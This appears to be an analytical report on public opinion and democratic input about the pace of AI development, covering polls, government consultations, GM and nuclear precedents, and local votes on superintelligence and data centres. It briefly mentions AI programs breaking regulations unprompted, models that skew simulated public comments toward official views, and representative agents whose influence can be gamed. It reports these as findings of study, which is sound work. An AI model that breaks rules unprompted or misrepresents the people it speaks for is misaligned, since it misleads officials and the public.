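In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports a party gap in an Economist/YouGov poll from the same month, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and some Republicans may be following his lead, but a slim majority of Republicans disagreed with him about the pace.

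In the ABC poll, more people said AI was good for them personally (50%) than said it was good for society (42%). One third saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction.

### How the answer moves with the wording

In late September, 39% of Americans in an Ipsos poll for Reuters said AI was having a negative effect on society. Three weeks later, 57% in an Ipsos poll for ABC and The Washington Post said it was bad for society. Opinion probably did not move 18 points in that time. Half of the respondents to the first poll were not sure or did not answer, while 99% of respondents to the second chose a side.

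Offering a middle option has a similar effect. When Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and 39% said it does more harm than good. People can cite a respectable poll to claim either that most Americans think AI is harmful or that most do not.

Polls that ask about the pace of AI give more consistent results. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January Fox News poll in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly, 33% about right and 6% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63%, 19% and 2% for the same answers in February, with 16% not sure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% chose "too fast" in a May Economist/YouGov poll. The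 "about right" share varies most, probably because some people choose that answer when "not sure" isn't offered.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This question measures surprise rather than support for slowing AI, though the two can sound similar, and an AI enthusiast could give the same answer.

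Pollsters often ask people to choose between caution and competition, and large majorities choose caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the December 2025 Fox poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

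Few people will reject a policy described in the poll question as safe, responsible or careful. AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately instead of choosing between them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Caution ranks well ahead, but either-or questions don't show how many people care a great deal about competition.

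Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely, but majorities in two other polls supported restrictions on superintelligence. In September 2023, 63% of voters told YouGov that regulation should actively prevent it, according to Vox. The Future of Life Institute published a poll with its October 2025 statement on superintelligence, reporting that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, and that only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

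These results are compatible. "AI" includes tools that half of Americans consider good for them, while superintelligence does not yet exist, so nobody would have to give it up. The 64% also includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe and people who never would. A company with a convincing safety case would satisfy only the first group.

### Who pays for the question

News organisations or research centres ran most of these polls. Campaigners commissioned several of those that asked about prevention or prohibition:

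- The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that presses for tighter rules on AI, commissioned the September 2023 poll and another that YouGov had conducted a month earlier.
- The Future of Life Institute commissioned the 2025 poll published with its statement. The consultancy that ran it describes the method in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

The August 2023 poll of 1,001 people first made public caution about AI widely known. Vox reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Its reporter noted that the racial mix was a little unrepresentative, with 7% of respondents identifying as Hispanic. The result has held up reasonably well. News organisations asking similar questions in 2026 found majorities of 55% to 71%.

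The sponsor's influence shows more in the choice of questions. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,118 people, in five different ways, about the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does. A majority rejected it each time. In one version, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful models can become even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. Unlike most poll questions, this one mentioned a drawback of restriction, and asking in several forms was good practice. But Vox observed that answers about a technology that does not exist are hard to interpret.

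In 2025, Bryson Gillette published a margin of error of 2.2 points for its 2,000 respondents, which matches the formula for a simple random sample. The firm weighted its sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, where the same formula would give 3.1. A difference of this size would not change a result as lopsided as 64% to 5%.

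### Outside the United States

In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that wants to ban superintelligence. TIME reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" models, close to the American figures on superintelligence.

Surveys that compare many countries are mostly about AI products and their use. In autumn 2025, Ipsos surveyed about 21,000 adults online for Google in 21 countries, including India, Japan, Brazil and several in Europe (Ipsos, 2026). A technology company that sponsors a survey has as much of a stake in the results as a campaign group does, and it has little reason to ask whether the public wants a pause in AI development.

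The best-known Chinese figures also measure attitudes to AI products, not support for slowing AI development. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The survey is fair evidence that urban Chinese internet users like AI products, but people can like a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down, as many Americans do, so it is no basis for predicting how the Chinese public would respond to an international pause.

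### How opinion has changed since 2021

The longest run of comparable answers comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which regularly asks Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has barely changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

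The jump followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The flat stretch is harder to explain, because AI systems became far more capable during it. People may have settled on a view early, or the question may be too general to detect changes in how worried they are. Unlike Pew, Fox found a rise, with 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%.

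Small changes between polls deserve little attention. Reuters reported that the share of people who saw AI as having a negative effect on society had risen from 36% in August to 39%, its highest level since March. If the August sample was about as large as the later one, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

### What company staff and the public expect

In 2023, AI companies and the public differed most obviously over how fast to develop AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the August 2023 poll appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people much more cautious. The gap has since narrowed, at least among company leaders and the more than a thousand employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing.

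In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic published August 2026 surveys of its own staff and of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly on how fast it would improve.

Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress. Those most confident in AI may also have been the most likely to answer. The staff's forecast may be right, but the fact that they work at Anthropic isn't enough to show that it is.

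Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the ABC poll, only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive. An AI company employee who wants to slow AI development is probably thinking of AI systems that build their successors, while a lorry driver who wants the same may be thinking of self-driving lorries. A rule limiting automated AI research might satisfy the employee without addressing the driver's worry.

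### What the polls can support

The most consistent result is that few Americans want AI to go faster. In 2026, between 2% and 8% said it was moving too slowly, and 13% thought a slowdown would be bad. This result holds across different pollsters, sampling methods and wordings, so it is more reliable than any single poll that finds a majority for slowing down. It is strong evidence against the claim that the public supports the race between companies. Support for a complete stop is much weaker than support for a slowdown, except when the question is about superintelligence.

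Polls also show that people do not know whom to trust with the decision. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of the ABC story, reports that 49% trust neither party and that two thirds think the federal government is doing too little to regulate AI. When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first, although 82% of voters had told YouGov in 2023 that they did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. The voters who picked the industry may have trusted politicians less. Fox did not report a referendum or a citizens' panel as an option.

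Most poll respondents answer without hearing any evidence. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, tries to correct this by briefing people before asking their views. Its August 2025 questionnaire explains, for example, that some AI programs have broken regulations without being instructed to and have treated groups unfairly by race or gender. Respondents at least know what problem a proposed rule is meant to solve. But whoever writes the briefing decides which facts people see, and respondents can't question an expert or argue with one another.

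Briefing poll respondents also does not ensure that anyone acts on their answers. The CBS and Reuters interviews ended more than a week before the White House Accord, which set no limit on the pace of AI development.

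## Open consultations run by governments

In an open consultation, a government publishes a document with questions, and anyone who hears of it may reply at any length. Governments have usually asked the public about AI this way.

### How a consultation runs

Officials write a consultation paper with questions, often after talking to companies and academics. They announce it on a government website and set a deadline. Recent AI consultations have stayed open for between nine days and nine weeks. Replies come from whoever has the time and interest. Staff then sort them into themes, increasingly with software, and write a summary for the people who will decide. Some governments publish the replies and a response to them, while others publish only the finished policy.

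The rules for handling replies vary by country and type of document. Since the 1980s, English courts have required public bodies that consult to do so while their plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously consider the replies. Officials who meet these requirements may still reject every reply.

### The American duty to respond

When a US federal agency writes a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires it to publish a proposal and invite comments before the rule takes effect. Courts read the Act as also requiring the agency to respond to significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were correct. A judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored such a comment. The number of people who make a comment matters little under this test, so an agency is more likely to have to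 answer one engineer who finds an error in a proposed safety limit than a million people who send the same form letter.

Agencies use some of the public comments they receive. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years. Nearly three quarters went to the Federal Communications Commission, including 25 million in a single 2017 proceeding on internet rules, many of them from organised campaigns. The researchers grouped near-identical comments and found that agencies responded to between 27% and 87% of the groups, depending on the agency. The agencies agreed with a quarter of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They also took wording directly from 26% of the comments that matched a newly added provision. AI models did the matching, and human checkers agreed with about 95% of a small sample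 of their labels. An agency might have chosen the same wording anyway, so the figures may overstate the commenters' influence.

An agency that issues a request for information has no duty to respond to the comments it receives. That duty applies to rule-making, because a rule binds people and a court can overturn it. An agency issues a request for information earlier, while it is gathering ideas, and may or may not follow it with a report or plan. If the agency ignores the replies, the people who sent them have no rule to challenge. The US government issued requests for information in 2024, about AI models whose files anyone can download, and in 2025, while preparing its AI Action Plan.

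### "GM Nation?"

The nearest precedent for asking a whole country about a technology is "GM Nation?", a debate on genetically modified (GM) crops that the British government sponsored in the summer of 2003. British shops had sold a few GM foods since the 1990s, but British farmers were not yet growing GM crops commercially. The official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, record that the government promised to consider the public's views alongside those of its expert advisers when it decided whether to allow commercial growing.

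An independent board ran the debate while other groups reviewed the science and the economics. The board had to fight for resources, and an organiser recalls in an Open University recording that it got its budget doubled and won more time. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until that June, says in the same recording that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

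The board first held workshops, mostly with people who had taken no part in the GM controversy, and used their concerns to frame the questions for debate. The Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* describes the next stage as six regional events followed by several hundred local meetings. McCarthy, a journalist who covered the final report, put the total at 675. People could also fill in a feedback form with thirteen statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions. One of the open questions asked under what circumstances they would accept GM crops in the United Kingdom, so they could answer "never".

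The board received 36,557 completed forms. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reprints its analysis. Of the respondents, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in the country, 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of contaminating other crops, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. The board looked for signs of an organised campaign in a random sample of 200 forms and found only three that copied the same list of questions.

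### Volunteers and recruits

The board also recruited ten small groups, excluding anyone with much knowledge of the GM controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members could explore the subject in between. Like the volunteers, the recruits did not want GM crops introduced soon. But most had no fixed position, and they were more willing to see medical benefits and favoured delay over a permanent ban. By the second meeting they were more convinced of some medical benefits and more worried about the risks.

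Campaigners took this as proof that the more people learn about GM, the less they like it. Ten groups are too few to establish that for a whole country, and a larger survey gives some reason to doubt it. MORI, a polling firm that later became part of Ipsos, interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people just after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Opposition had been 56% in February and 46% in June, so it fell during the months when the debate was in the news.

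Most people in both groups thought scientists knew too little about long-term effects on health (85% of the survey sample and 93% of those who returned feedback forms). But 56% of the survey sample thought GM crops could help people in developing countries, compared with 13% of those who returned forms. The questions were not identical, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

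The volunteers' forms were therefore good evidence of people's worries but not of how many wanted a ban. Horlick-Jones and colleagues concluded, according to the Open University, that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate suggested. They called the debate innovative but flawed, and blamed the short timetable, the small budget, political pressure and a lack of expertise in designing such exercises. According to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004), a committee of MPs called the debate an opportunity missed because it had engaged few people who did not already hold views.

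### What the government did with the answer

On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the government would oppose commercial growing of the tested GM beet and oilseed rape under the farming methods used in the trials. It would agree in principle to one GM maize, subject to conditions (Hansard, 2004). The decision followed field trials in which the GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than conventional crops, and the GM maize was better.

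John Whittingdale, for the opposition, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government was going to ignore it. Beckett replied that the advisory commission had proposed the debate to explore people's concerns and questions, not as a referendum. She also argued that most people wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labelling, and that the government was providing all three. This was a fair summary of the national survey but a generous one of the forms, on which more than half of respondents had written "never". FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the board's finding that participants had suspected the debate was "only a camouflage" for a decision already taken.

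Three weeks later the maize's developer, Bayer, gave up on it. The Liberal Democrats' *Opportunity for rethink on GM crops* (2004) quotes the company calling the variety "economically non-viable". By mid-April, Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004) reported no realistic prospect of commercial GM crops in the UK for several years. The opponents got much of what they wanted, but the debate was probably only a small part of the reason. The government's economic study had already found that hostile customers and cautious supermarkets would limit any profit, and the government's conditions made the maize even less attractive.

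### Three governments ask about AI

Australia, Colombia and the United States each held an open consultation on AI in 2023 or 2024. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares the three.

| | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for | Nine weeks | Nine days | Five weeks |
| Replies | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Replies per 100,000 residents | 1.9 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
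| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published replies | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 74% |
| What officials did with the replies | Published a response linking concerns to actions | Thanked people for improving a draft that kept its structure | Reported having listened, without explaining what changed |

The third row gives replies per 100,000 residents. Australia had about 26.6 million residents in 2023, so its 510 replies come to about 1.9 per 100,000. "GM Nation?" received roughly 61 forms per 100,000 residents, about thirty times the Australian rate, and MPs still criticised it for reaching too few people.

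Britain's AI consultations drew no more replies per person than Australia's. A member of the House of Lords reported in the City AM article *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* that a survey for the national AI strategy and the consultation on the 2023 plan for AI regulation each drew just over 400 replies, or about 0.6 per 100,000 people.

Low numbers would matter less if the respondents resembled the population or covered the main points of view. In Colombia, only one reply came from someone classed as an individual and three from civil society organisations. The ministry had published the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not link to it in the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. In the United States, officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered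 only a few. Australia tried hardest to involve people. About 550 attended its roundtables and an online town hall, more than sent written replies, but the government did not disclose who they were. Interest may have been unusually high, because a public inquiry was reporting at the time on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems right for Colombia, which published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. It also fits the United States, where the official in charge told an audience that his agency had "listened to concerns" six days before the comment period closed. It is harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group on safeguards, though the group lasted less than a year. The Australian government also answered points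 from specific submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, so people who replied could at least see how it had responded to their comments.

Australia, the United States, Colombia and Britain held open consultations on AI, but none asked whether companies should continue to develop more capable AI. Australia came closest by inviting views on whether to ban any high-risk uses of AI completely. The United States asked about the risks and benefits of releasing a model's files to everyone, so respondents could argue for keeping the files private but were not invited to argue against training the model. Colombia asked for comments on its objectives and priorities for a roadmap to "ethical and sustainable" adoption, assuming that AI would be adopted. Britain asked which principles regulators should apply.

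### Washington and Ottawa in 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Trump had already ordered that the plan serve a policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". Officials invited people to suggest concrete actions on topics including chips, energy, regulation, national security and safety standards. They received more than 10,000 comments by the mid-March deadline, about three per 100,000 residents. People were free to ask for a halt to AI development, but officials were collecting ideas for staying ahead and had no reason to treat a halt as one.

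The plan, *Winning the Race*, appeared in July. One of its first recommendations was another request for information, this time on federal regulations that hinder AI. Because the comments informed a plan instead of a rule, the White House did not have to explain why it had accepted some and rejected others, including any that asked for slower development.

In October 2025, Canada's government gave people 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. It asked how to keep the country's research strength, speed up adoption, attract investment and build public trust while dealing with the risks. More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter protesting against this "national sprint". ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026), from a Canadian civil liberties coalition, sets out the complaints that industry dominated the task force advising the government,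 that the questions put economic benefits ahead of harms, and that AI was reading the replies.

The critics launched their own People's Consultation in January 2026 and kept it open until mid-March. They invited views on "whether–and how" Canada should adopt and govern AI, and accepted anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to an expert analysis. Sophie Toupin, one of the academics supporting it, wrote that democratic participation must include "saying no". The consultation's question was wider than the government's, though it concerned adopting AI in Canada more than the pace at which foreign companies develop it. The rival process has the same weakness as "GM Nation?", probably in a stronger form, because its organisers had publicly opposed the government's approach before inviting responses. They promised to publish the submissions and send them to the government, which had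 no duty to answer.

An online exercise in Taiwan did ask the public about the pace of AI development. City AM reports that Audrey Tang, then the digital affairs minister, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, to run forums in which a chatbot presented people with different arguments before surveying their views. Participants could agree or disagree with statements including "AI development should be slowed down by governments". Other governments could easily have included such a question in their consultations, so leaving it out was a choice. Acting on the answer would have been harder for most of them, since few countries have a frontier developer to slow down.

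### When AI reads the replies

Reading thousands of letters is slow, so governments have begun to use AI models for part of the work. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven US federal agencies that report using AI tools to help analyse comments. The British government has built a tool, Consult, which finds themes in the replies and lets officials choose which themes to use. Its developers say analysing one recent consultation cost less than £240 in model fees.

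Language models are good at telling whether a writer is for or against something. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a US proposal about what food shops must stock if they accept food stamps. In a sample of 150 comments, each model matched human judgements of support or opposition 93–96% of the time. But the models organised the arguments very differently. When they could name their own themes, Gemini and GPT produced about 235 each on average, while Mistral produced 137.

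The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of themes two lists shared by the number of different themes across both. The average overlap between different models was about 0.03, which is what two models would get if each listed 100 themes and they shared six (6 ÷ 194). Some of the difference is only in wording, since "cost" and "economic burden" count as separate themes. Giving the models a fixed list of 17 themes written by experts made most of the deep disagreement disappear, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid it, because the comments still made several arguments at once. A human reader reviewing the models' labels often identified a theme that none of the models had found.

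The choice of themes matters for a question like whether to pause AI. An official who chose them in advance, for a strategy on AI adoption, might include "safety concerns" but not "do not build this". A model sorting the responses would then put a demand to stop under safety, perhaps correctly given the themes available, and the official would read that people wanted better safeguards.

The public seems fairly relaxed about governments using AI to analyse consultation responses if people stay involved. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 144 people who learned about Consult and discussed it in small groups in 2025. Afterwards, 60% felt positive about its use and 18% negative, and 85% considered human oversight necessary. Only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, and more than three quarters still worried that someone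 could manipulate the model. Nesta, an innovation foundation, ran the sessions with the government team that built the tool, and that team checked the scripts of the explanatory videos, so participants may have heard a somewhat favourable account. Canadians who distrusted their government's consultation were more critical. In a statement on the CCLA (2026) website, the sociologist Jonathan Roberge argues that AI tools can hardly process a public consultation about AI itself.

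### When AI stands in for the public

A government could go further and ask AI models what the public would say. Spangher and colleagues tested this by asking models to criticise proposed US rules and comparing the results with comments from the public. Only 18–30% of the AI criticisms matched a real one. The models tended to raise general objections, without the evidence and personal experience that people supplied. Most also leaned towards the official view, agreeing with up to 68% of the claims from government commenters and as little as 26% of those from labour unions. Telling a model to speak as a particular kind of person did not fix the skew. An agency that relied on simulated comments would underestimate opposition, particularly from organised workers.

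In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tried a more careful version, in which an AI agent interviews a real person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In the study, 746 Americans each tried this method and two alternatives for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. On a ten-point scale, they gave an average of 7.6 to joining a discussion with AI agents in person, 6.9 to sending an agent, and 6.1 to telling a single AI system their views and letting it decide. They rated sending an agent about as fair as taking part in person. This is decent evidence that people would accept an agent when they cannot attend, but the researchers did not compare it with a discussion among humans, and participants could not use the budget to ask for slower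 development.

Agents can also gain influence for the wrong reasons. In almost 6,000 further discussions, the researchers had agents represent simulated people and measured how close each person's preferred budget was to the one the group chose. The group's budget was closer to a person's preference if the person told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if the agent spoke later, or if it ran on Claude instead of one of the other four models. Organised groups would soon learn to write such instructions, much as campaigns have learned to send form letters. Among the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

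## Referendums and local votes

Unlike a consultation, a binding referendum obliges the government to carry out the result. No electorate has yet voted on whether companies should develop more capable AI. But voters have decided on nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, and in 2026 Americans held dozens of votes on data centres, where companies train and run AI models. AI was also an issue in the US midterm elections of 3 November.

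### Three national votes

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on a law to start up the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf. Construction had begun in 1972, and the station was ready to run. The "no" side won with 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of some 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than against nuclear power. He stayed in office and won the next year's election. Within weeks of the referendum, parliament banned the start-up and required another referendum for any future nuclear station, and Zwentendorf has never produced nuclear power.

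Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Six reactors were running and six more were finished or under construction. Voters chose among three options, called "lines". Lines 1 and 2 would let all twelve reactors run, then phase them out at a pace that protected jobs and welfare. Line 2 also included commitments on energy saving and public ownership. Line 3 would start no more reactors and close the six working ones within ten years.

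Line 2 won 39.1% of the vote, line 3 won 38.7% and line 1 won 18.9%. The other voters handed in blank papers. No option kept nuclear power for good, so a politician could truthfully report that 97% had voted to get rid of it, or that 58% had voted to run all twelve reactors. The vote was advisory, but parliament responded by setting 2010 as the end date for nuclear power. All twelve reactors went into service, ten were still running in 2010, and six run today.

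On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops, which no Swiss farmer was then growing commercially. The moratorium did not cover research or imports. In 1998, voters had rejected by two to one a much broader proposal to ban GM animals and any release of modified organisms. Parliament has extended the moratorium several times without another popular vote, and it now runs to the end of 2030.

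Austria's vote shows that voters can still stop a project late, but only if they are willing to abandon what the builders have finished. Swiss voters had no finished work to abandon. Frontier AI looks most like Sweden's case, because companies already have models in wide use and are building larger ones. Anyone drafting a ballot on AI would have to decide what happens to the existing models and the larger ones, and whether voters could choose to stop, slow down or continue. The Swedish result suggests that the design of the ballot would matter about as much as the campaign.

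None of these votes stopped a technology outside the country that voted. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine reached Austria and Sweden. The area planted with GM crops worldwide roughly doubled in the 15 years after the Swiss vote. A national refusal still gave voters much of what they wanted, because they did not have to live near the power station or the crops. Refusing to develop AI would give them less, because models trained abroad could still reach them.

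Only a vote in the United States or China could directly halt much frontier development, and neither country holds national referendums. Some American states do hold binding votes, and 23 let citizens put measures on the ballot, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. These include California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Californians could conceivably vote on training frontier models, although companies could move the training to another state and Congress could override the result.

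### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

Bloomington, Indiana, has come closest to a local decision on AI itself. A resolution drafted for the Bloomington Common Council (2023) urged Congress to impose a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In June 2026 the council unanimously opposed research on such systems until they are safely aligned with human well-being, as Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026) reports. On 4 November it voted 7–0, with two members absent, to ban distributing or deploying superintelligence within city limits.

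Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city could not currently enforce it because experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence and when it will arrive. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), he hopes that hundreds of cities will pass similar bans and force lawmakers at higher levels to take the matter seriously. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, called the ordinance well intentioned but pointless. He compared it to banning drugs that are "too strong" without defining "too strong".

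Rollo's first draft of the ban would have allowed repeal only if 95% of eligible voters agreed. Turnout in American local elections is far below that, so the ban would have been permanent in practice. The council removed this clause, along with possible fines for users. The 2025 call for "strong public buy-in" has the opposite fault of setting no threshold. A workable rule would need a threshold that voters could reach.

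Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) quotes her as saying that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle". She was especially troubled that enforcing the ban might require the city to monitor private digital activity. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that she also feared discouraging researchers and investors. Overriding the veto required six of the council's nine votes at its 2 December meeting. On the day of the veto, Rollo still hoped to agree on a version that the mayor would sign.

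### Councils and voters on data centres

Far more local decisions have concerned data centres than AI models, because a data centre needs land, power and usually a local permit. Officials made many of these decisions without a public vote. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a request to rezone land for a data centre in 2025 after local opposition. By July 2026 at least 17 Indiana counties had imposed moratoriums and two had banned new data centres outright, according to Indiana Public Media's *Data center moratorium advances for Indianapolis* (2026).

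The Indianapolis council voted 23–1 in August for a pause on new data centres until the end of 2027, subject to approval by the city's development commission. WIBC's *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote* reports that the pause would not affect three data centres the city had already approved. The one opponent, Michael-Paul Hart, wanted clear building standards instead. He expected developers to spend the pause drawing up plans for when it ended, which is a reasonable worry about any pause without a plan for what follows.

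Minneapolis ran into that problem in November. Its moratorium was about to expire when the mayor vetoed the council's replacement rules, which he called "a de facto ban". The council voted 7–5 to override him but needed nine votes, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination* (2026). CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026) quotes the council's vice president as saying that the city then had no regulation of data centres. Tulsa, Oklahoma, avoided a similar gap on 2 December by extending its moratorium to 31 March, according to KJRH's *Council extends data center moratorium* (2026).

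Earlier in 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 12,000 people, voted by around two to one for a new restriction on data centres. The vote did not affect a $15 billion data centre that Oracle and OpenAI were already funding there. Common Dreams' *Small Wisconsin City Overwhelmingly Passes First-of-Its-Kind Measure Restricting AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the measure as giving residents a veto over all future projects, while MultiState describes it as requiring voter approval of tax incentives. If MultiState is right, a developer who did not need a tax break could still build without voter approval.

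On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 40 results against data centres and one in their favour. The measures differed widely in what they would do:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, often only on large data centres | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
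| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Rezoning or other steps that would have helped a data centre | 6 | Defeated |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | Defeated |

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) ran under a headline wrongly claiming that all ten states had voted to ban data centres. Only five towns or cities passed a full ban, and nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. Still, voters had sided against data centres in 46 of the year's 47 measures by mid-November, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, had proposed more than half of the November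 measures.

Trenton, in south-west Ohio, is a typical case. Residents organised against two projects that developers had proposed there, and in November 80% of voters approved a city charter amendment banning data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception to the national pattern. There, 75% voted against extra review of industrial projects, including data centres, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026).

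Some places now require public consent before certain projects can go ahead. Grove City, Ohio, will require a public vote on developments above set limits for land, electricity or water. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require one for any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, where Ballotpedia News (2026) reports an $8 billion proposal for an 800-megawatt campus. These rules specify who votes and which projects need a vote, so the result shows whether the public has agreed. They are the clearest working examples of public buy-in connected with AI, although they apply to buildings rather than AI models.

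### What a local vote can stop

A town can refuse a data centre, delay it, make it smaller or force it to move elsewhere. It has much less power over projects that already have approval. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects approved projects, and WVXU expects Ohio projects with permits to go ahead largely as planned. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the December ballot was on up to $55 billion in bonds for two linked projects, not directly on whether anyone could build them.

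Local bans have had little effect on the industry's computing power so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 bans have delayed three developments with a combined 2.3 gigawatts, less than twice the capacity of the Port Washington site. Companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. Many local bans apply only to sites of 25 megawatts or more, so some of these sites would be exempt.

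Local limits could even help the largest developers. The National Law Review cites early market commentary that existing data centres are becoming more valuable because new ones are harder to build. If so, a company that already controls plenty of computing power would face less competition from newcomers.

Widespread refusals could make training more expensive and slow it somewhat, but better algorithms let developers get more from the computers they have. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's researchers assume, a developer that lost two thirds of its planned computing power would need roughly an extra year to reach the same ability. The 2.3 gigawatts reported is far smaller than a loss on that scale.

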